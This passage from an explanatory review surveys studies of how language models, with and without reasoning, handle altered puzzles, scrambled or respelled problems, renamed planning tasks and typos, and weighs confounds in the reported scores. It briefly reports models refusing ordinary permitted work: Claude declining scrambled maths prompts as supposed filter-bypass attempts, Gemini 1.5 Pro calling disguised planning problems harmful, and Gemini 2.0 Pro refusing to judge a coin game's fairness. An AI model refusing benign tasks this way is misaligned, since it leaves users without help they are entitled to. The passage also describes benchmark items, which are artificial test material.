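| 2,000 tokens | 28.7% | 51.5% |
| 6,000 tokens | 50.0% | 39.7% |
| 10,000 tokens | 57.4% | 36.0% |
| No cap | 72.8% | 29.6% |

More reasoning steadily raised accuracy on the original problems and lowered it on the altered ones. With the tightest cap on reasoning, the model did much better on the altered problems than on the originals, so the altered ones must have been easier for it. That explains why a little reasoning was enough, but not why more reasoning lowered accuracy. The researchers compared each paragraph of the reasoning with solutions to the original and altered problems. In wrong responses, later paragraphs increasingly resembled the solution to the original, which suggests that the models reverted to it.

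This is the opposite of the result on MATH-Perturb, where reasoning-trained models increased their lead. The difference may arise because hard changes in MATH-Perturb usually require more mathematics, which long reasoning helps with, whereas an altered rabbit puzzle requires only one short step. A model that keeps reasoning about the puzzle has little to gain and more chances to abandon the right answer.

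The size of the effect is uncertain. The 80 puzzles come from only ten ideas, so a model that tends to mishandle one classic puzzle could lose points on several items. The mathematics set is also small and heavily selected, since a language model proposed 450 variants of AIME problems and only 34 passed checks by another model and a person. The effect also varies by model. Thinking lowered Qwen3-32B's score on the puzzles by 30 points but hardly changed Gemini 2.5 Flash's.

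### Could the odd condition be a typing error?

A model that overrides an odd condition may be making a sensible guess about what the user meant. In one of Mukhopadhyay and colleagues' puzzles, three ants on the corners of a triangle all "randomly pick the clockwise direction". The expected answer for the probability of a collision is 0, since all the ants walk the same way. GPT, Gemini and Claude models answered 3/4, the solution to the classic puzzle in which each ant picks a direction at random. One wrote that it was reading the phrase as "randomly pick a direction". Many people would read it that way too, because a random choice needs more than one option.

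Other errors are harder to defend. In the usual version of a puzzle about choosing the safest of three rooms, the third room is safe because its lions haven't eaten for years and so are dead. In the altered version, they haven't eaten for 3 days. One model still chose the lions' room, with the false explanation that the lions would be dead or too weak to be dangerous after 3 days.

When a condition in a problem looks like a mistake, the best response is often to point it out and answer both versions of the problem. But these tests score only the final answer, so a model that openly corrects the supposed mistake and gives the usual answer gets the same score as one that silently ignores the condition.

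If models are correcting supposed typing errors, telling them that there are none should help. Yan and colleagues added a statement that the problem was correct and that the model should follow its literal wording. Across all models, the average gap between the original and altered problems shrank only from 52 points to 47. In the three closest pairs, the warning helped the standard model more:

| Model family | Gain with reasoning | Gain without reasoning | Advantage after the warning |
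|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 3.4 points | 6.1 points | −0.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 4.2 points | 8.6 points | −6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 and V3 | 3.7 points | 8.6 points | −1.0 |

With the warning, reasoning therefore had no advantage in these pairs. OpenAI's o1 was an exception, gaining 11.1 points to GPT-4o's 6.6 and scoring 41.0% on the altered problems.

But the warning also lowered Gemini 2.0 Pro's score on the original problems from 81.9% to 44.4%, partly because the model became too literal. When asked whether a coin game was fair, it refused to answer because the puzzle didn't define "fair".

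Jang and colleagues got a larger benefit from warning Qwen3-32B, with little loss of accuracy on the original problems. On altered AIME problems, the best of their three warnings raised accuracy with thinking on from 29.6% to 42.6%, close to the 43.4% the model scored with thinking off and no warning. On altered MATH-500 problems, accuracy rose from 30.6% to 40.5%, still below the 47.1% scored with thinking off and no warning. Suspicion of typing errors could therefore explain much of the harm from thinking in this model. However, picking the best of three warnings overstates the benefit, and a warning might also have improved accuracy with thinking off.

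None of these warnings told the model that someone had altered a familiar problem. Yan and colleagues came closest when they included the original problem and its solution in the prompt as an example and assured the model that the new problem was correct. Nine leading models then scored an average of 12.5 points higher on the altered problems. o1 reached 49.4%, but DeepSeek-R1 reached only 29.0%. Even with both versions in the prompt, the models missed at least half of the changes.

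The problems with no solution were the most resistant. For 32 of the altered text problems, the correct response is that the question can't be answered or the event can't happen. o1 gave this response 13.8% of the time, the standard model GPT-4.5 13.1%, and DeepSeek-R1 3.1%. With the assurance and one worked example of an unsolvable problem, the rates rose to 41.3% for o1, 58.1% for GPT-4.5, and 11.3% for DeepSeek-R1. Reasoning training didn't make models more likely to say that a problem has no solution.

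### Medical questions and the human comparison

Doctors can also make this kind of mistake. When a habitual method stops someone from seeing a better one, psychologists call it the Einstellung effect. In *Limitations of large language models in clinical problem-solving arising from inflexible reasoning*, Kim, Podlasek and colleagues (2025) wrote 100 multiple-choice questions to trigger this effect in language models. One describes a patient who takes blood thinners and seems likely to have a brain bleed, but was born without a brain. In response to another, about an unreliable blood pressure reading on an amputated limb, o1 suggested measuring blood pressure on the forehead with a special cuff, which doesn't exist.

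Five physicians averaged 66%. The best models were DeepSeek-R1 with 52%, DeepSeek-V3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro with 50% each, and o1 with 48%. With only 100 questions, DeepSeek-R1's 2-point lead over DeepSeek-V3, its standard counterpart, is too small to distinguish from chance. The prompts included solved examples from MMLU, which may have lowered DeepSeek-R1's score, as few-shot prompts tend to do. Because the examples were ordinary exam questions, they may also have encouraged the habits that the test penalises.

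The physicians' scores provide a human baseline, which most of the altered mathematics and puzzle sets lack. But on 20 of the 100 questions, most of the physicians chose an answer that the key marks as wrong. Kim and colleagues argue that flawed questions would have made the models answer inconsistently, whereas DeepSeek-R1 was usually consistent. That doesn't rule out mistakes in the key, because a model that consistently gave the right answer to a question with a wrong key would be marked wrong each time.

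The distribution of errors is more persuasive. The physicians scored 36% on those 20 questions and 73% on the other 80. DeepSeek-R1 scored 51% on the 20, which implies about 52% on the rest. The questions that were hard for doctors weren't especially hard for the model, so its weakness seems to be different from theirs. But Kim and colleagues didn't pair each question with an ordinary version, so we can't calculate how much the twist lowered the physicians' or the model's accuracy.

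### Riddles without the trick

The models in these studies date from 2025 or earlier. Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026), in *The Riddle Riddle*, tested newer ones on 30 popular riddles and versions with the trick removed. In one riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday. The answer is that his horse is called Sunday. In the altered version he rides out on Monday, so the ordinary meaning of the days is enough to explain the story. A hundred people answered six questions each.

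| | Original riddles | Trick removed |
|---|---|---|
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |
| Nine models, average | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.0% | 86.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 43.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97.7% | 34.6% |

People did much better on the altered riddles than on the originals, while every model did worse. Most people resisted giving a clever answer, even though asking "How is this possible?" about an ordinary weekend invites one. The scoring also accepted some clever answers, such as a horse called Sunday that leaves on a Monday.

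We can't tell from this study whether reasoning would have helped. The researchers prompted the models for one answer and a one-sentence explanation, and they report that no model used its thinking mode. They left every model except Qwen3.5 on its default settings, so this is true only if none of the others has thinking mode on by default.

They also gave each model the first 40% of every original riddle and asked it to continue word for word. The better a model could recite a riddle, the more likely it was to solve the original and fail the altered version. But a model can memorise many riddles and still solve most of the altered versions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each recited 43% of the riddles almost perfectly, and Gemini solved 86% of the altered ones.

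## Encoded text, renamed objects and changed rules

A problem can keep its logic without its familiar wording, names or conventions. When the text is encoded, as in the shifted-letter version of the cafeteria problem, a model may decode it wrongly, or decode it correctly and then make a mistake in solving the problem.

The final score doesn't distinguish decoding failures from reasoning failures. Written steps could help with either decoding or reasoning, since decoding a paragraph letter by letter also takes many careful steps.

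### Scrambled competition problems

*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* applies 13 reversible transformations to the 2024 and 2025 AIME problems without changing the mathematics. Nearly all the prompts state the transformation rule in plain English and tell the model to decode the text before solving the problem. (The exception inserts "not not" before some words and needs no decoding.) Some transformations swap words, for instance by defining "most" to mean "least". Others reverse the text, interleave two problems, or write the problem into a grid. In the two "snake" transformations, the text winds back and forth along the rows or down and up the columns. The question "Find the sum of 23 and 6." would look like this, with underscores for spaces:

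```
Horizontal    Vertical
F i n d _     F s u a n
s _ e h t     i _ m _ d
u m _ o f     n e _ 3 _
a _ 3 2 _     d h o 2 6
n d _ 6 .     _ t f _ .
```

On the 2024 AIME, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99% when the problems were written in a horizontal snake grid and 65% when they were written in a vertical one. The thinking-only version of Qwen3-30B scored 16% and about 1%. Both grids contain the same problems, so the difference must come from decoding the text or from the effort that decoding takes up. A vertical grid separates neighbouring letters and breaks up the tokens that the model normally reads.

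The study tested eight reasoning-trained models. GPT-5.4's accuracy fell by an average of only 3% across the transformations, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 8%. Two of the five open-weight models did far worse, with drops of 47% for Qwen3-30B and 53% for Nemotron-7B. (The abstract puts the largest average drop at 54%, and the paper doesn't specify whether these figures are points or shares of the original score.)

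Claude 4.6 Opus's score fell by 52%, largely because it refused most of the prompts that involved manipulating symbols. The researchers suspect that its safety filters misclassified scrambled text as an attempt to bypass them. The study counts refusals as wrong answers, which is reasonable for measuring how often users get an answer, but the resulting score is almost no evidence of how well Claude reasons about scrambled problems.

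Responses that reached the limit of 32,000 tokens also counted as wrong. When the problem was written around the edge of a rectangle, Nemotron-7B scored 0% and averaged 27,000 tokens, so many of its responses probably reached the limit. The limit explains less of Qwen3-30B's failure on the vertical snake, where the model averaged only 13,000 tokens.

Decoding seems to be the main obstacle for the open-weight models. All eight models did fairly well when the transformation replaced whole words. When it split words into characters, Qwen3-30B and a 70-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek model fell to 0% on some transformations. A model that can solve ordinary AIME problems but none of the scrambled ones has probably failed to recover the text. The researchers could have confirmed this by scoring the decoded text, but they scored only the final answers.

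They ran a separate experiment that needed no decoding. Models had to solve several ordinary problems in one response, and only the last one counted. Every open-weight model tested was less accurate on the last problem when it had to solve others first. A long decoding stage might interfere with later reasoning in the same way, so some models could decode a problem correctly and still solve it less well than the original.

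These results show that reasoning training alone doesn't make a model robust. GPT-5.4 and Nemotron-7B both have it, though they also differ greatly in size and training. The results can't show whether reasoning training gives an advantage on scrambled text, because the study included no standard models and told every model to reason step by step.

### Likely and unlikely messages

Language models can make decoding errors even when they have learned the rule. They are first trained to predict text, so they may produce a likely message when the correct one is unlikely. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested whether OpenAI's o1-preview still had this tendency in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. The tasks were decoding messages in which every letter had moved a fixed number of places along the alphabet, decoding Pig Latin, reversing lists of words, and swapping articles such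 as "the" with the word before them.

On the alphabet cipher, o1-preview scored 92% when the correct message was most probable and 47% when it was least probable. The rule is equally easy to apply to both, so a model that followed it would score the same on both. The five older models, all without reasoning training, showed the same pattern on all four tasks, though o1-preview was often more accurate. It also tended to use more tokens when the correct output was improbable.

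Reasoning training helped more with uncommon tasks. The older models were much better at some common tasks than at rare variants of them, such as forming an acronym from the second letter of each word instead of the first. o1-preview did almost equally well on both. It scored 100% on ordinary acronyms and 99.9% on second-letter ones, although it used far more tokens on the second-letter ones.

But scores that close to 100% can make a difference hard to see, so McCoy and colleagues made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview sorted the words into alphabetical order much more accurately than into reverse order. When the messages were less probable, it was better at decoding a shift of 13 letters, which is common online, than a shift of 12. Its advantage over the older models was largest on rare tasks, though it still did better on common ones.

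This preference probably makes scrambled AIME problems easier to decode, because the decoded text is ordinary mathematical English and a model can guess a garbled word from its context. It could also cause errors if a problem contained an unusual condition, since the model might decode it as a more familiar one.

### Planning with renamed actions

Blocksworld is a set of planning problems about stacking blocks. A model gets the starting arrangement, the goal and the rules for moving blocks, and has to list the moves in order. *PlanBench* (2022) includes disguised versions in which misleading words or random strings replace the names of the actions, objects and relations. "Pick up" might become "attack". The rules are still complete, so the new names make no difference to a conventional planning program.

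The version disguised with misleading words is called Mystery Blocksworld. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023), two early models, GPT-3 and its instruction-following successor, found the shortest plan for at most 8 of 600 disguised problems.

Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024), in *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, compared later standard models with o1-preview and o1-mini on 600 problems with three to five blocks. None of the prompts behind these scores included a solved example:

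| Model | Plain names | Misleading names |
|---|---|---|
| o1-preview (reasoning-trained) | 97.8% | 52.8% |
| o1-mini (reasoning-trained) | 56.6% | 19.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 59.3% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| *o1-preview's advantage over Llama 3.1 405B* | +35.2 | +52.0 |
| *o1-preview's advantage over GPT-4o* | +62.3 | +52.8 |

Whether o1-preview's advantage grew or shrank depends on which model it is compared with. All the standard models fell to about zero, so GPT-4o could lose only 35.5 points, whereas o1-preview lost 45. The relative drops are more informative here: o1-preview lost 46% of its score, and the standard models lost 99% or more. The change also reversed one ranking, as o1-mini trailed Llama by 6 points with plain names but led it by 18 with misleading ones.

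The misleading names had been public for some time, so Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new version with random strings as names. o1-preview's score fell further, from 52.8% to 37.3%, and o1-mini's fell to 3.5%, while earlier models had scored zero on such problems. The new version also described the problems in a formal planning language instead of English, so the change of names may not explain all of o1-preview's drop.

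Adding a solved example slightly raised most of the standard models' scores on the misleading version, but none reached 5%. It lowered o1-preview's score from 52.8% to 41.6%, which is consistent with other evidence that examples can hinder reasoning-trained models. Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score on the disguised problems because it refused to answer them on the grounds that they were harmful, much as Claude later refused scrambled mathematics problems.

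Even with plain names, o1-preview solved just 23.6% of 110 problems that required plans of at least 20 steps. Some errors on disguised problems may therefore be ordinary planning errors that unfamiliar names make more likely.

*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (2024) describes separating translation from planning by giving the model a dictionary from the disguised names back to the plain ones. A model that can plan and can follow the dictionary should then do nearly as well as on the plain version. If the gap remained, trouble identifying the underlying problem couldn't explain it. Valmeekam and colleagues didn't test o1 with a dictionary, so we can't tell how much of o1-preview's 45-point drop one would have removed.

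Newer models lose much less. In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) generated 360 new tasks from eight kinds of planning problem, some with hundreds of blocks, and replaced all the names with random strings. A program checked every plan. The paper's current version includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, which came out in 2026.

| Model | Solved, plain names | Solved, random strings | Relative drop |
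|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | 5.7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | 12.9% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | 25.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | 11.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | 40.8% |
| GPT-4.1 (standard) | 20 | 0 | 100% |

GPT-5's lead over GPT-4.1 shrank from 185 tasks to 152, or from 51 percentage points to 42. This is another floor effect, since GPT-4.1 had solved only 20 tasks to begin with and its score had little room to fall. Corrêa and colleagues attribute GPT-5's improvement largely to reasoning training, but it is also a newer model.

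The best conventional planner in the study solved 234 tasks. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved slightly more with plain names and about as many with random strings. It used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed tasks and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, which may have caused part of its small drop.

A model could cope with new names by recognising the original problem. In its written reasoning, Gemini often did this for four of the eight kinds of problem, including Blocksworld and the box-pushing game Sokoban, and never for the other four. With the new names, it solved 7 fewer tasks in each group, falling from 104 to 97 where it often recognised the problem and from 141 to 134 where it never did. If recognition explained its robustness, it should have lost more in the second group. Most of its ability to plan with meaningless names therefore seems to be general, although it may still have learned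 useful methods from similar problems.

A study of logic puzzles shows why checking the plan itself matters in such tests. In *Structural reasoning — or surface-level sensitivity?*, Es-Sebbani, Marquer and colleagues (2026) generated puzzles from "either this or that" clues, worded as statements about teams, rooms or doors. Models had to decide whether each puzzle had a solution and, if so, give one. On the smallest puzzles of one solvable type, the standard model Llama-3.3-70B and the reasoning-trained Qwen3-Next-80B both correctly labelled every puzzle solvable. But only 1.7% of Llama's solutions fitted all the clues, compared with 91.7% of Qwen's. Llama also labelled nearly all the unsolvable puzzles solvable. Scoring only the yes-or-no answers to solvable puzzles would not have revealed Qwen's advantage of 90 percentage points.

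### New rules for familiar tasks

Renaming leaves the rules of a task unchanged. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) instead changed a rule or assumption in each of 11 familiar tasks, while keeping the tasks recognisable. They called the altered versions counterfactual tasks. For arithmetic, they changed the number base. In base 9, the digits run from 0 to 8, so 7 + 5 is written 13 (one nine and three ones).

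The researchers tested four standard models with and without the phrase "Let's think step by step". These are some of the results for GPT-4, in the version of March 2023, with CoT's advantage calculated from the scores:

| Task and change | Usual rule, without / with CoT | Changed rule, without / with CoT | CoT's advantage, usual → changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-digit addition, base 9 | 100.0% / 98.2% | 23.4% / 38.6% | −1.8 → +15.2 |
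| Two-digit addition, base 8 | 100.0% / 98.2% | 82.3% / 60.2% | −1.8 → −22.1 |
| Card game SET, one rule reversed | 100.0% / 100.0% | 21.0% / 61.0% | 0 → +40.0 |
| Notes of a melody, new key | 48.2% / 64.3% | 20.4% / 44.9% | +16.1 → +24.5 |
| Running Python code, lists numbered from 1 | 58.4% / 73.5% | 18.6% / 24.8% | +15.1 → +6.2 |
| Legality of chess openings, knights and bishops swapped | 73.8% / 87.8% | 50.0% / 53.6% | +14.0 → +3.6 |
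| Placing objects on a map, directions turned by 180° | 79.0% / 98.0% | 6.0% / 9.0% | +19.0 → +3.0 |

GPT-4 did much worse under every changed rule, with or without CoT, but CoT's advantage grew on some tasks and shrank on others. It grew most in base 9 and SET, where GPT-4 already scored 100% under the usual rules without CoT, so CoT could not raise the score. On the chess task, half of the openings were legal, so guessing would score about 50%, and GPT-4 scored close to that under the changed rule both with and without CoT. The 2023 results therefore don't show that CoT generally protects models from changed rules or that it generally stops working under them.

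Asking weaker models to reason step by step could lower their accuracy. On base-16 addition, Anthropic's early Claude model scored 32.4% without the request and 6.6% with it, and Google's PaLM-2 fell from 23.4% to 1.2%.

#### Understanding a rule and applying it

GPT-4 usually understood the changed rules in arithmetic and chess but failed to apply them. Wu and colleagues tested its understanding separately with an easier question about each rule. For arithmetic, the model had to give the next whole number, such as 20 after 18 in base 9. GPT-4 passed this check 90% of the time, but added correctly in base 9 only 38.6% of the time with CoT. In chess with knights and bishops swapped, it always gave these pieces' positions correctly, but was barely better than guessing at judging whether openings were legal.

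The checks don't rule out that weaker models misunderstood the changed rules. Claude gave the right next number in base 9 only 47.5% of the time, so it may have made many of its addition errors because it misunderstood base 9.

Giving GPT-4 16 solved examples that included the steps raised its accuracy in base-9 addition from 38.6% to 88.4% and shrank the gap between base 10 and base 9 from about 60 points to 11.5. GPT-4 could evidently do most of these sums but didn't reliably find the procedure without examples. Wu and colleagues didn't report results for the same examples without steps, so we can't tell whether the steps or the examples helped more.

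Difficulty may explain part of the remaining gap. The researchers acknowledge that base 11 has an extra digit to handle and that sums in base 9 tend to be longer than in base 10. But difficulty can't easily explain the differences between the unusual bases, where practice seems to matter more than closeness to base 10. GPT-4 did better in bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, than in bases 9 and 11, which are closer to base 10 but rarer.

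A single wrong answer can also show how a model failed. In an example from *Benchmarking Abstract and Reasoning Abilities Through A Theoretical Perspective* (2025), the standard model DeepSeek-V3 used CoT to add 411 and 421200 in base 5 and answered 422211 instead of 422111. Ignoring the base would have given 421611, so the model was working in base 5 and got one digit wrong.

Other errors are harder to classify. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) compares base 7 with base 10 in reasoning-trained models, using numbers of up to ten digits. In base 7, 5 + 6 is written 14, so the scoring program rejects the answer 11. A model that answers 11 may have ignored the base, or it may have used base 10 as an intermediate step and not converted the result to base 7.

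Sometimes a changed rule adds a skill that the original task didn't require. Models do worse on letter analogies when the alphabet is shuffled, which requires them to find each letter's position in an unfamiliar list. Some researchers took this drop as evidence that models only match familiar analogies, but *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models* (2024) attributes it to counting, a known weakness of language models. If that is right, the drop isn't caused by a failure to decode or to reason by analogy.

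### Respelled languages

Linguistics olympiads give students phrases in an unfamiliar language, with translations, and ask them to work out the grammar. A model that already knows the language can skip that work. *LingOly-TOO* (Khouja, Yang and colleagues, 2025) removed this shortcut by respelling the languages in 82 problems from the UK Linguistics Olympiad, with up to six respelled versions of each problem.

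The respelling must preserve any pattern that the solution needs. In Turkish, for example, the suffix meaning "without" is spelled -siz after e or i and -suz after o or u. Those vowels can change places with other vowels only in pairs, because otherwise the rule would be much harder to find. Two medallists from the international olympiad checked a sample and confirmed that the same steps still solved the problems. Solvers don't need to decode anything, because the translations in the problem use the new spelling throughout.

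The best score fell from about 59% on the original problems to 48%, achieved by GPT-5, on the respelled ones. GPT-5 scored 29% when the researchers counted only its worst result across each problem's versions.

Reasoning helped on the respelled problems. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 44% with thinking on and 30% with it off. This comparison isolates the effect of reasoning better than most on/off comparisons because the prompt asked for only the answers in a fixed format, which discouraged models from writing steps when thinking was off. OpenAI's o3-mini scored 31% at high effort and 13% at low effort. At low effort, 17% of its responses were empty, mostly because its reasoning exceeded the token limit, but that is too few to explain the 18-point difference.

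Much of the drop seems to come from models no longer being able to use what they remember about a language, which lowers their scores without making their reasoning worse. When the researchers removed the information needed to work out the answers, GPT-4o still scored 8% on the original problems, partly by translating Welsh from memory, but only 2% on the respelled ones. On the harder problems, scores also fell more for languages with more speakers, which models see more often in training. On a Japanese problem and a Finnish one, the average drop was 59 points.

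Unfamiliar spelling may also make problems harder for anyone, human or model. Khouja and colleagues randomly assigned 172 people to original or respelled versions of six easy problems, and the respelled group scored 5.8 points lower (p = 0.059). On the same problems, the reasoning-trained models lost about as much as people did, while the average drop across all models was 8.6 points. At least on easy problems, then, the reasoning-trained models' drop is not evidence of a weakness specific to machines.

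Unusual letter sequences could also lower scores by producing unhelpful tokens. The researchers tested this on a multilingual model, Aya-23-35B, by splitting the text into single letters, and its score on respelled problems fell from 5.0% to 3.5%. This is weak evidence against the explanation, because the model could already solve very few of the problems.

To rule out memorised answers, the team also used five problems from the 2025 olympiad before they appeared online:

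| Model | Original | Respelled |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, thinking on | 25% | 20% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 25% | 15% |
| *Advantage* | 0 | +5 |
| o3-mini, high effort (reasoning-trained) | 10% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 16% | 9% |
| *Advantage* | −6 | −1 |

All four models still did worse after respelling, so contamination can't explain the whole drop. The reasoning-trained models' scores fell less in both comparisons, but with only five problems and imperfectly matched models, differences of a few points could easily be due to chance.

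## Experiments that vary the prompt and the disruption together

When Elhady and colleagues varied both the prompt and the answer options, chain-of-thought prompting kept its 14-point advantage over direct prompting. Other researchers have compared several prompts on renumbered problems, text with typos, and misleading code. Their results disagree, partly because of wrong answer keys, token limits and small samples.

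### New numbers under four prompts

In *Program-of-Thought Reveals LLM Abstraction Ceilings*, Zhou, Bardoliya and colleagues (2026) gave six models GSM8K and MATH problems with new numbers. The variants come from ReasonAgain, a dataset that pairs each problem with a short program that calculates the answer from any set of numbers. The team used 6,701 variants of 1,121 GSM8K problems and 1,513 variants of 268 MATH problems.

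They tried direct prompting (on the standard models only), zero-shot CoT, CoT with a majority vote over ten responses, and program-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes a Python program and a computer runs it. The arrows in these tables show the change from the original problems to the average over the new versions.

| GSM8K | Direct | CoT | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% → 62.5% | 91.9% → 72.5% | 88.9% → 75.7% |
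| Mistral-7B | 51.8% → 39.3% | 61.9% → 44.6% | 57.6% → 49.2% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 98.9% → 81.0% | 99.0% → 81.1% | 97.0% → 83.5% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning-trained) | not tested | 93.7% → 69.0% | 70.0% → 55.9% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning-trained) | not tested | 97.3% → 72.6% | 94.6% → 80.1% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (reasoning-trained) | not tested | 97.0% → 73.8% | 96.8% → 77.0% |

| MATH | Direct | CoT | Program |
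|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77.2% → 47.7% | 84.8% → 52.5% | 81.9% → 59.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 25.8% → 19.4% | 32.9% → 20.5% | 31.3% → 24.4% |
| Llama-4 Maverick | 99.8% → 71.8% | 99.9% → 71.5% | 94.4% → 70.8% |
| Qwen3-8B (reasoning-trained) | not tested | 89.8% → 45.2% | 47.5% → 36.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B (reasoning-trained) | not tested | 99.9% → 71.8% | 93.7% → 64.3% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp (reasoning-trained) | not tested | 99.6% → 67.6% | 96.3% → 66.5% |

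On GSM8K, CoT's advantage over direct prompting went from 9.3 points to 10.0 for Llama-3.1-8B but fell from 10.2 to 5.3 for Mistral-7B. On MATH, it shrank from 7.6 points to 4.8 for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.2 to 1.1 for Mistral-7B. Llama-4 Maverick did about equally well with both prompts throughout.

Maverick's direct scores are suspiciously high, though. A standard model seems unlikely to solve 99.8% of these MATH problems without writing any steps. The models could write up to 512 tokens, so they may have written out reasoning in their "direct" answers, as models often did in Ariel and colleagues' tests.

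On GSM8K, the reasoning-trained models lost more points than the standard ones. With CoT prompts, they lost 23 to 25 points, compared with 17 to 19 for the standard models. Qwen3-8B led Llama-3.1-8B, a standard model of the same size, by 1.8 points on the original GSM8K problems but trailed it by 3.5 on the new versions. On MATH, it led by 5 points on the original problems and trailed by 7 on the new versions. The difference between the two groups is less clear in relative terms, because Mistral-7B, a standard model, lost 28% of its GSM8K score, a larger share than any reasoning-trained model lost.

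Zhou and colleagues conclude that explicit reasoning doesn't necessarily make a model more robust. But no two of the six models form a matched pair, so differences in size and training could also have produced the pattern.

Writing programs reduced the drop on GSM8K for all six models. Five of them also scored higher on the new versions than they had with CoT, with GPT-OSS-120B rising from 72.6% to 80.1%. The exception was Qwen3-8B, whose drop narrowed only because it scored so much lower on the original problems than it had with CoT. On MATH, only Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B scored higher on the new versions with programs. A computer does the arithmetic when the program runs, so calculation errors probably caused part of the drop with CoT. These errors can't have been mostly random, because the majority vote changed the drop by less than 2 points for every model on both benchmarks.

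Rounding could cause errors that a vote wouldn't fix. Changing the numbers can turn an exact division into one with a remainder, which adds a rounding step that the original problem didn't need. For example, 48 books fill 6 boxes of 8, but 50 books need 7 boxes, and a program that prints 6.25 is wrong. In a related test, rounding the answers automatically raised Llama-3.1-8B's score on the new GSM8K versions from 69.2% to 76.0%. Its score on the originals was 83.6%, so rounding could explain nearly half of the 14.4-point drop.

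The researchers also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B on correct programs for GSM8K problems. After training, Llama-3.1-8B solved the original but failed a variant on 212 problems, down from 431. The reverse, failing the original but solving a variant, also became less common, and the model's overall drop barely changed, from 14.4 points to 13.7. Its results had become more consistent across versions of a problem, but most of this consistency disappeared when the researchers went back to CoT prompts.

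### Wrong answer keys and token limits

Mistakes in the answer key could also cause errors that a vote wouldn't fix, because ten correct responses would all count as wrong. Zhou and colleagues estimate that the key is wrong for about 8% of the GSM8K variants and 17% of the MATH variants. Even a perfect model would therefore score about 92% on the GSM8K variants and 83% on the MATH variants.

A rough correction is to divide each score by the share of correct keys, assuming that models never match a wrong one:

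| Model, CoT prompt | GSM8K drop, reported | GSM8K drop, corrected | MATH drop, reported | MATH drop, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4 Maverick | 17.9 points | 10.9 points | 28.4 points | 13.8 points |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.7 points | 18.4 points | 28.2 points | 13.5 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp | 23.2 points | 16.8 points | 31.9 points | 18.1 points |

The correction halves the strongest models' drops on MATH. The paper states that filtering out the bad items changed the drops only modestly, which is hard to reconcile with a 17% error rate unless the models would have failed many of those items anyway. Wrong answer keys explain much less of the difference between models. On GSM8K, the two large reasoning-trained models still lose 6 to 8 points more than Maverick after the correction.

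The token limit might explain that difference. Standard models could write up to 512 tokens and reasoning-trained models up to 2,048, including their reasoning. In *The Coupling Tax*, Qwen3-8B's thinking mode didn't catch up with its non-thinking mode on ordinary GSM8K problems until the limit reached 2,048 tokens. If harder arithmetic in the new versions pushed more responses over the limit, reasoning-trained models would lose extra points only on the disrupted problems, which matches the results.

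Qwen3-8B's scores with programs also suggest that something was cutting its responses short or making them unreadable. On the original MATH problems, its score fell from 89.8% with CoT to 47.5% with programs, even though the programs themselves should be short. The paper doesn't report how many responses reached the length limit. Until someone reruns the test with a higher limit, the larger drop for reasoning-trained models is weak evidence that they are less robust.

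### Typing errors

In principle, typing errors don't change the numbers in a question or the method needed to solve it. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) introduced such errors into a tenth of the words in each question. In one version they replaced a letter with its neighbour on the keyboard ("explains" becomes "expkains"), and in another they swapped two adjacent letters ("melted" becomes "meltde"). A third version added fillers such as "um".

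The researchers used GSM8K and three benchmarks that involve little mathematics. BoolQ asks yes/no questions about a passage, PIQA tests everyday physical knowledge, and HellaSwag asks which continuation of a text is most plausible. On GSM8K, Qwen3.5-9B's score fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong-key typos and to 56.9% with swapped letters, but only to 84.0% with filler words. The researchers attribute the harm to how text is split into tokens, because a misspelt word breaks into unfamiliar tokens while a filler such as "um" adds a familiar one.

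#### GPT-4o with and without CoT

Zhu and colleagues tested GPT-4o with direct and CoT prompts on 100 questions from each benchmark. On GSM8K, swapping letters reduced CoT's advantage over direct prompting by more than a third.

| GPT-4o on GSM8K | Direct | CoT | CoT's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 42% | 90% | +48 points |
| Wrong keys | 50% | 86% | +36 points |
| Swapped letters | 40% | 70% | +30 points |

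With only 100 questions, a score of 70% has a margin of error of about 9 points. The advantage shrank by 18 points with swapped letters, with a margin of error of 17 points if we treat the four scores as independent. That margin may be narrower if every condition used the same questions, but we can't calculate it without the individual answers. On the other three benchmarks, CoT had no consistent advantage to lose.

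The typing errors also changed some of the numbers. In the cafeteria problem, swapping the digits of 23 gives the cafeteria 32 apples, which changes the correct answer from 9 to 18. The answer key still lists 9, so a model that answers the altered question correctly is marked wrong, and it can't work out the original number by reasoning.

Zhu and colleagues found that four smaller models went from right to wrong 77% of the time when swapped characters changed a number, compared with 33% when they didn't. Such changes may be common. If a problem contains three multi-digit numbers and each has a 10% chance of a swap, the chance that at least one changes is 27% (1 − 0.9³).

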